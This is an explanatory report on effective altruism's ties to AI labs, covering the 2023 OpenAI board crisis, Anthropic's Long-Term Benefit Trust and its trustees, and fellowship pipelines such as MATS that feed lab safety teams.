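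Toner's account has changed little since May 2024, when she said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up fund. She also said that two executives had described psychological abuse by Altman and supplied screenshots. In her video testimony for the trial, she said the decision to fire him began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, rather than to any single act (Fortune, 2026). She also testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

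McCauley gave similar testimony about lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she traced to Altman's behaviour, and said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust him. She had also heard that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty.

Murati's evidence carries more weight than Toner's and McCauley's, because they were defending a decision that cost them their board seats. She had no known EA tie and had tried to bring Altman back during the crisis. In testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, she said Altman had told one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". She also said he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

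The main weakness of Sutskever's memo is its reliance on Murati. Most, perhaps all, of its screenshots came from her, and she was his only source for several of the worst accusations. One was that Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever never asked the company lawyer who was supposedly involved, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, because it "didn't occur to" him. He called the whole process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors' distrust seems to have been real, but they acted on evidence they had barely checked.

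Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the trial did not settle whether the board should have fired Altman. Musk's lawyers did use the testimony of Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Sutskever had apologised in 2023 for his role in the firing, but now stood by it, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

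Distrust of Altman and fear of AI partly overlap as explanations for the firing. McCauley testified that she and others doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who regarded ChatGPT as an ordinary product might have tolerated an evasive chief executive, especially while the company was arranging a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. EA ideas may have made Toner and McCauley less willing to do so. But taking the dangers of AI seriously was part of their job as OpenAI directors, and Sutskever took them just as seriously without any tie to EA.

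### Whose votes decided it

The board had six directors, so firing Altman took four votes. Altman and Brockman were never going to vote for it, so any one of the other four could have blocked it. Toner's and McCauley's votes were necessary, but so were D'Angelo's and Sutskever's, which EA reasons cannot explain.

The size of the board mattered at least as much as anyone's philosophy. It had nine members until 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left for unrelated reasons. The four votes that removed Altman would not have been enough on the old board. Sutskever testified that he had thought about replacing him for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

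If someone friendly to Altman had held Toner's or McCauley's seat in November 2023, the vote to fire him would have failed three to three. (If Toner had left without a replacement, as Sutskever and Altman had discussed, the remaining three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman.) In that sense the EA connection made a difference, because Karnofsky's seat had passed to an outsider who did not owe the position to Altman.

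Toner and McCauley would probably have voted the same way without any ties to EA. D'Angelo had the same memo, had heard the same complaints, and came to the same conclusion. The movement did influence OpenAI by helping to put independent people on the board, but there is little sign that its ideas decided how they voted.

### OpenAI's later boards

The new board expanded in March 2024, when Altman rejoined it with Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024, and the financier Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of machine learning, also joined and now chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Rosie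 Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the directors who replaced the old board lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Most foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Summers and Simo had left by June 2026, when D'Angelo was the only remaining director from the board that fired Altman (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined next, in July (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an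 IPO looms*, 2026).

Nobody on the board had a known EA tie for almost three years after Toner and McCauley left, until Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Karnofsky has since advised. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, and he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who for a time led Open Philanthropy's funding of AI work. Counting his advisory work but not his wife's job, one of the foundation's eleven directors has a documented EA tie as of December 2026.

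Christiano's stated reasons for joining do not depend on EA. He wrote that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quoted his statement the next day. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions and emphasised his work testing AI models for the US government. He sits on the safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

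The foundation also employs Jacob Trefethen, who used to direct science and health grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He runs the foundation's programme on curing diseases and is not on its board.

### Votes against leverage

In November 2023 the board had clear authority to fire Altman, and no court overturned its decision. It backed down because about 97% of the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire Altman's team. If the directors had refused, they would have kept control of the nonprofit but lost nearly all the staff who ran its business.

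Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly about the firing either way. They did, partly because many owned shares, and the coming sale would have let them cash some in at a price that depended on OpenAI staying intact. The board also gave them very little reason to take its side. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, and called the firing "amateur city". The directors had a long memo of accusations but published none of it. Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's evidence, was by then working to bring Altman back.

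It is unclear how much a better explanation would have helped. Publishing the memo would have exposed its sources, and its weakest claims might have been disproved within a day. The directors might have done better to check the accusations and get Murati's public support before they voted. Even then, they would have been asking employees to risk large sums over how honest Altman had been with a board most of them hardly knew.

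The board's formal power won some concessions. Altman returned without his board seat and had to accept an investigation, while D'Angelo stayed on the board. But Altman rejoined the board within four months.

The foundation could still replace the company's whole board, though doing so would put far more money at risk than in 2023. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a listing would add outside shareholders who could sell quickly if a chief executive was in trouble. The safety committee can require changes to a model or delay its release. This narrower power may be easier to use, because few employees would resign over a month's delay.

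## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its trustees

Anthropic's founders wanted outsiders to have power over the company without sitting on its board. At OpenAI, that power belonged to the board itself, which answered to no shareholders and fired the chief executive directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats for people who neither own a stake in the company nor manage it, and these trustees choose most of its directors. The first five trustees all had ties to EA, so the trust is the most likely place for the movement to hold lasting power over a frontier lab.

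### How the trust works

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this pushes directors to put stockholders' money first, even when a decision could harm everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but this status gives them no incentive to do so. The founders therefore created the trust as a stockholder with no money at stake.

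Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its 2021 investment round, which Jaan Tallinn led. Given his worries about AI, Tallinn had little reason to object, though it is unclear whether he asked for it. The company then spent two years testing the legal design and announced the first trustees in 2023.

The trustees' power comes from one share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, this share generally lets them elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of the board's seats, currently four of seven. The share has no economic value and no vote on other matters. The trustees gained their power in stages, starting with one of five directors.

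Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the trust, describe its internal rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must serve the company's mission rather than any particular beneficiary. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

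Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major steps, but they can't veto a step just because they are owed notice of it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions. The trustees would probably have to do this through the directors they elect. According to the prospectus, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

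If executives planned to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could not vote on the release. They could urge their four directors to stop it, and replace any who refused. Those four would then have to outvote the other three, and perhaps dismiss the chief executive if he resisted. This could take weeks, so the trustees are better placed to change who runs Anthropic than to stop a particular launch.

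In 2023 there were three ways to change the trust itself:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said that the required supermajority would rise as the trustees' power grew. It kept the trust agreement private for three years, until the agreement came out with the prospectus as one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

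### What changed at the listing

People who bought Anthropic's stock when it listed on 19 November 2026 got very little say in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that they could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each but are together capped at 49.9% of the general vote. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

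The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company. This share decides most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, so ordinary shares would have given him little control. The founders can give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do, and still keep this vote.

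If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report published as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover.

The founders' share carries no vote on the four Class T directors. Anthropic's employees, who receive Class E shares, are a more direct check on the trustees. These shares have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters, and holders lose them if they join a rival.

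凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains how employees can overrule the trustees. One of the trustees' four directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees nominate that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a staff vote.

That one seat can decide who controls the board, because the trustees choose three directors freely and the founders normally choose another three. If the two groups split, the designated director has the deciding vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. This seems right for the designated seat, but it does not apply to the trustees' other three choices.

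Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires that committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trustees choose most of its board. So the trustees' power allowed a founder to join the committee that can challenge them. She is only one member, and the others may disagree with her.

Under the 2023 rules, the trustees had to consent to any material change to the trust's rights unless a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. If those rules still applied when Anthropic added the employee vote, the trustees probably agreed to this limit on their power.

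### Who the trustees have been

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The table lists everyone who had served as a trustee by November 2026, along with the ties each had to effective altruism through jobs or grants.

| Trustee | Time on the trust | Background | Documented EA tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Job: former managing director of GiveWell |
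| Kanika Bahl | 2023; left after October 2025 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Grants: GiveWell has directed money to her charity |
| Zach Robinson | 2023; left after October 2025 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Job: Effective Ventures, then the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | Job: first director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded |
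| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Job: technical advisor to Open Philanthropy |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Grants: Open Philanthropy has funded his think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice | None known |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |
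| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Harvard physicist | None known |

Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were then the only trustees for more than a year.

Fontaine joined them in June 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2026). Anthropic linked his appointment to the growing importance of AI for national security. According to Anthropic, when Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Shah said the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between nations.

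Seven months later Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the prospect of a senior job there could weaken their independence as much as a few shares would. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic to get the job, but a rule making former trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt.

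When Bernanke joined on 9 July, Anthropic highlighted his leadership of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. In October, Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. Stubbs said that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help AI serve humanity in the long term.

Bahl and Robinson had both left by the time Stubbs arrived. Anthropic may have wanted fewer trustees from the effective altruism movement before it sold shares to the public, or the two may have reached the end of their one-year terms. No public explanation seems to settle why they left.

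### The directors they chose

The trustees' first known choice for the board was Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, who joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026. The fourth is Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Anthropic did not say that the trustees had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination.

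None of the four has a known tie to EA. The other directors in October 2026 were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, whom investors had elected.

Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. The four board seats that the trustees fill had all been occupied for less than seven weeks when he left. For the next five months, the board had three directors the trustees had elected and three they had not. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the two groups.

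The trustees probably did not expect a fight with the founders, since they left the seat empty for so long. They had not given up their majority permanently, because they could have filled the seat quickly if a dispute had started.

### Did the trust give the movement control?

In 2023 an observer could reasonably think that the trust might give effective altruists control of Anthropic. All five trustees had ties to the movement, and Robinson was running one of its central organisations at the time. The trustees would choose their own successors and, within four years, most of the board. They could have filled both bodies with like-minded people for decades.

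Every trustee had an EA tie when the trustees chose Kreps and Hastings for the board, but both were technology executives from outside the movement. EA ties became rarer among the trustees as they gained the right to elect more directors. By November 2026, Shah was the only trustee who had worked for an EA organisation. That organisation, GiveWell, mostly compares global health charities, so his job there is weak evidence of his views on AI. Fontaine's tie is weaker still, because a grant to the large think tank he heads does not show what he believes.

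Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the company's founders already knew many people in effective altruism. The trustees' ties to the movement may be better evidence of where the founders looked for people they trusted than of the movement gaining power over the founders.

EA may still have affected the trust through the first trustees' advice, which is mostly private. Christiano knew far more about alignment than most company directors do, and he could have changed some decision during his months on the trust without the public knowing. But he has no obvious successor. Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as including AI safety, yet the four in November 2026 come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That seems fair, and it is an odd result if the movement was in control,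 because most of its members who care about Anthropic would have wanted trustees who knew about AI safety.

### Is the trust too weak to matter?

Some criticism of the trust has come from within effective altruism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the trust's failsafe apparently lets stockholders overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, drew on company documents from the State of Delaware. These gave the voting thresholds for changing the trust, but all of the author's concerns remained in some form. The author considered it slightly good news that the documents revealed nothing worse.

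By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the certificate that let other shareholders override the trustees. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent. Any power to dissolve the trust had to come from the trust agreement, which was still private.

The listing changed who could use a failsafe of this kind. A supermajority must be more than half, and the public's shares carry at most 49.9% of the general vote. If the founders' share counts towards the total, outside investors cannot abolish the trust without the founders, and the founders need some investors to join them. This protects the trustees from shareholders who only want higher profits, but much less from the founders, who could probably find allies among investors if the trustees threatened the share price.

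The founders' influence over the trustees may matter more than any of the trust's written terms. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Anthropic's leaders must be consulted about new ones. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". According to Morley and colleagues, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but the public, whose interests the trustees are meant to protect, has no such right.

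Even so, the trustees are not powerless. Four of the seven directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the trustees can fill three of the seven seats without the agreement of the founders or staff. To fill a fourth, they need the support of either the nominating committee or the employees. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors lost because nearly all the staff turned against them after the vote. Anthropic's employees can oppose the trustees earlier, but only over one seat, and they could still threaten to resign.

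There is no public example of the trustees acting against Anthropic's wishes. They are not known to have removed a director, elected one whom the founders opposed, or criticised a decision in public. Their closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) fills only a few pages of a document the company publishes. The closest thing to a visible change in their power was a reduction, through the employee vote.

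This record is weak evidence that the trustees could not act. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected them to interfere only in rare decisions with very high stakes, and a trustee who changed an executive's mind in private would leave no record. The company may not have done anything that they thought worth opposing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

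Such a test might be a dispute over whether to release a dangerous but very profitable model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's board must make that decision. The trustees apparently chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, so they would at least have two allies close to the issue. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The trustees have no comparable power, so they would have to act through the board and would need to learn of the danger early enough to do so.

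## How people move from EA organisations into lab safety and policy teams

Many more people with EA ties have joined the labs as employees than as directors or trustees. Some were friends of the founders, and others came through courses, fellowships and grants funded by EA donors, often without knowing anyone at a lab when they started.

These courses, fellowships and grants form a pipeline, a repeated route that has identifiable stages and is open to people without connections. Each stage selects some applicants and prepares them for the next, and the route keeps working when the people who run it change. A few friends who hire each other may influence a company just as much, but they soon have no more friends to hire.

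Shultz (2026) dates Dario Amodei's involvement in EA to 2008, when he took an interest in GiveWell, in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a hostile piece that summarises *New York Times* reporting. Amodei became good friends with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other future founders of Anthropic were reportedly strongly interested in EA while they shared a house in San Francisco. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Daniela Amodei calling her brother "a very early GiveWell fan".

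Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. AI safety training programmes cannot have supplied many of them. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that about forty people were in the office when he joined in autumn 2022. MATS, now one of the largest programmes, was about a year old at the time.

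### The stages and who pays for them

People often first hear the arguments about AI risk in a university EA group or a free introductory course. Open Philanthropy has paid student organisers and funded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit whose AI safety course grew out of one that effective altruists ran in Cambridge.

Many then turn to 80,000 Hours, which gives free one-to-one career advice and runs a job board that lists vacancies at the labs, at non-profits and in government. Open Philanthropy has long been the main funder of 80,000 Hours too, so the labs can reach people who already think AI is the most pressing problem, largely at a donor's expense.

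Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from EA donors, have both made grants to individuals who needed time to study, or had to leave a job, before they could do research.

Research fellowships are the route that most resembles the work of lab safety and policy teams. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that began at Oxford, runs three-month fellowships on AI policy. MATS focuses on technical research but also takes people who work on governance. Open Philanthropy has funded both. In 2023 MATS described its purpose as expanding the "talent pipeline" for AI safety research.

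About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in eighteen, received offers. According to MATS, language models did much of the early sorting. Mentors, who include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then ranked the applicants who had chosen them. A lab researcher can therefore help choose a fellow, supervise them for 12 weeks and then recommend them for a job.

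According to MATS's advertisement, each fellow that summer received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, that comes to about $3.2 million, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. When a lab hires one of them, charitable donors have already paid for that person's training.

Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, and the two wrote a paper together. Treutlein began a PhD and since 2024 has worked at Anthropic, where Hubinger had also moved. Nina Panickssery worked with Hubinger at MATS in 2023 before joining Anthropic, and has since mentored MATS fellows herself. MATS presents Treutlein and Panickssery as success stories in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

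Training and personal connections overlap in such hires, because MATS gives people who knew nobody at a lab a contact there. In its 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 123 alumni took part, and the successful ones were probably more likely to respond. Without a comparison with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected, it is hard to tell how many would have found the same jobs anyway.

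A MATS fellow doesn't have to be an effective altruist. MATS advertises on the EA Forum and takes EA money, but someone could complete the fellowship simply because they are interested in how neural networks work.

### The question about giving away shares

Vendrov recalls that Anthropic wanted to hire him after interviewing him, but he was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. An Anthropic recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov said yes, though he found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his answer.

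In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, a column critical of the movement, Stock (2026) writes that Vendrov was asked the question in an interview and resigned before he received any shares. Vendrov's own account is that the question came after the interviews. That makes it somewhat less likely that the recruiter was testing him, though a person still waiting for a contract could easily feel pressure to agree. Vendrov also warns that he wrote very little down at the time and gives only the gist of what people said.

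Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to his account. The recruiter may simply have been describing a benefit, since Anthropic matched early employees' donations of shares. Shultz reports that the company still encourages new hires to commit some of their equity to charity.

By Vendrov's account, the recruiter named no charity or cause, so a devout Catholic or an opera patron could have agreed as readily as an effective altruist. But the question would have seemed least strange to people who had already considered giving away much of their income, and in 2022 many such people in AI were effective altruists.

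One Anthropic applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question was not originally part of the interview process, according to *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026). Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025. Mills also reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

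Anthropic could probably assume more often that its recruits cared about safety when most of them came from the AI safety community. Even then, not everyone did. When someone at lunch said that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things.

### What the numbers can show

Between late 2021 and September 2026, 631 people took part in MATS, which says that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2025, MATS counted more than 200 alumni across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation and several other organisations. Neither figure shows how many alumni work at AI labs.

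Many fellows do not go to a lab. MATS reports that, of those who stayed on for an extended fellowship after one 2024 programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 33% were doing independent research.

A job at a lab is not necessarily a safety job. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, three people who had completed the programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, though one also worked on alignment. A count of alumni at labs would include both.

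The movement's own survey measures opinions better than careers. Many respondents put AI risk first, but they are not necessarily potential recruits, since a chemistry teacher with no plans to change jobs can hold the same opinion.

Conference registrations give a rare comparison between labs. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was over twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has ties to EA, though the figure hardly flatters Anthropic, whose leaders were then keeping their distance from the movement.

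Anthropic then had roughly 2,000 employees (Olson 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), so at most 1.5% of its staff had registered. The share who were effective altruists could be higher or lower, because most effective altruists at the company may have stayed at home, and some of those who registered may have been curious or hiring. The three recruiters are good evidence that Anthropic saw the conference as a place to find staff, but weak evidence of what the recruiters believed.

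Anthropic almost certainly had fewer employees than the other four labs combined, so the gap between them was even wider per employee than in the raw count. Location explains some of the gap, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it doesn't explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both in San Francisco.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by late November 2026. It had added about 3,000 in less than ten months, nearly five times the number of people who have ever taken part in MATS, so the pipeline can have supplied only a small part of that growth. It could still supply much of a safety team of a few dozen people, in which case its share of the whole company's staff would greatly understate its importance. No lab seems to have published the most useful figure, the proportion of its safety and policy staff who came from EA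 organisations or EA-funded programmes.

### Senior people who skipped the stages

The best-known moves from EA organisations to labs bypassed student groups and fellowships. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded GovAI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. Dafoe left to join DeepMind in 2021 and led its work on the long-term governance of AI. GovAI, itself a stage on the route into labs, kept training people under new leadership, as one would expect of a pipeline rather than a group of friends.

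Karnofsky's move to Anthropic in January 2025 owed more to personal ties. Anthropic did not announce the hire, which became public the next month after he updated his LinkedIn profile. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he joined as a "member of technical staff" and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to the dangerous capabilities of its models. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, not to his wife or brother-in-law.

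Another lab might well have wanted to hire him too, given his record of funding AI safety work. But Anthropic's leaders would surely have known about him even if no fellowship or job board had existed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since early 2019 and had led a team that examined the beliefs about AI behind its grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that he would help design Claude's character, meaning the values and behaviour that Anthropic tries to give its model. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at a double-digit percentage, and thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee.

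Carlsmith is a good example of how a recruit could bring ideas into a lab. He had developed his views in public over several years, and he and Anthropic agreed that he could keep writing about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. But the company already had people working on Claude's character, and outsiders have very little evidence of how much his choices differ from theirs.

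He also worried that Anthropic was hiring too much of the safety community's talent, because people concentrated in one company might come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise it. He accepted that he was adding to this problem, partly because he thought the job suited him better than any similar one elsewhere.

### Leaving again

Paul Christiano moved in the opposite direction when he left OpenAI in early 2021. The evaluation team at his Alignment Research Center later became METR, an independent group that tests the labs' models. He had kept ties to EA organisations while at OpenAI by advising Open Philanthropy, and he has since become involved with OpenAI again through its foundation.

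The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are a better test than one person's career of whether people generally move from labs back to EA organisations, because so many people left within a year. OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

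Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that spring, estimated in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still there. His estimate depends on whom he counted, but nobody disputes that the losses were heavy.

Several of those who left had come from EA organisations or ones close to them. Kokotajlo had worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in the movement. Miles Brundage, who left in October as OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team, had been at the Future of Humanity Institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body. OpenAI fired him in April over an alleged leak, which he disputed, so his case is weak evidence of whether people choose to go back.

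Kokotajlo and Brundage both went on to found non-profits outside the labs. Kokotajlo's group forecasts the course of AI, and Brundage's promotes independent audits of AI companies. But the most senior people mostly stayed in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within the month, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed him there in August. Sutskever started his own AI company.

People can leave a lab's safety team quickly, but many then join or start another lab. OpenAI lost much of its safety staff, and some of the best-known went to Anthropic. Some effective altruists asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board that summer. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, so people could still find work there through the board while experienced staff were leaving.

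Owning shares makes it harder for staff to leave a lab. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI, even though he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the terms became public, and he kept the shares. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, gave up his equity to leave. Anthropic listed on the stock market ten weeks later, and he spent the day protesting outside its headquarters.

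People who have left can also discourage others from joining. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If that opinion spreads among people now in the fellowships, Anthropic may have to recruit more from elsewhere. There is little sign yet that the fellowships are short of applicants, and MATS moved to three programmes a year in 2026.

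## How effective altruism ranks the world's problems

80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy sent people and money towards AI safety because AI came near the top of their rankings of the world's problems. Effective altruists call this ranking cause prioritization. They compare whole problems, such as malaria or nuclear war, before comparing particular charities or jobs. Their concern with catastrophe also appears in the labs' safety policies.

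In 2012 GiveWell wrote that it thought most large foundations picked their causes almost entirely "from the heart", and only then looked carefully for good ways to spend the money. GiveWell Labs wanted to choose causes systematically too. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) said it was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and the chances of making progress.

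### Multiplying the three factors

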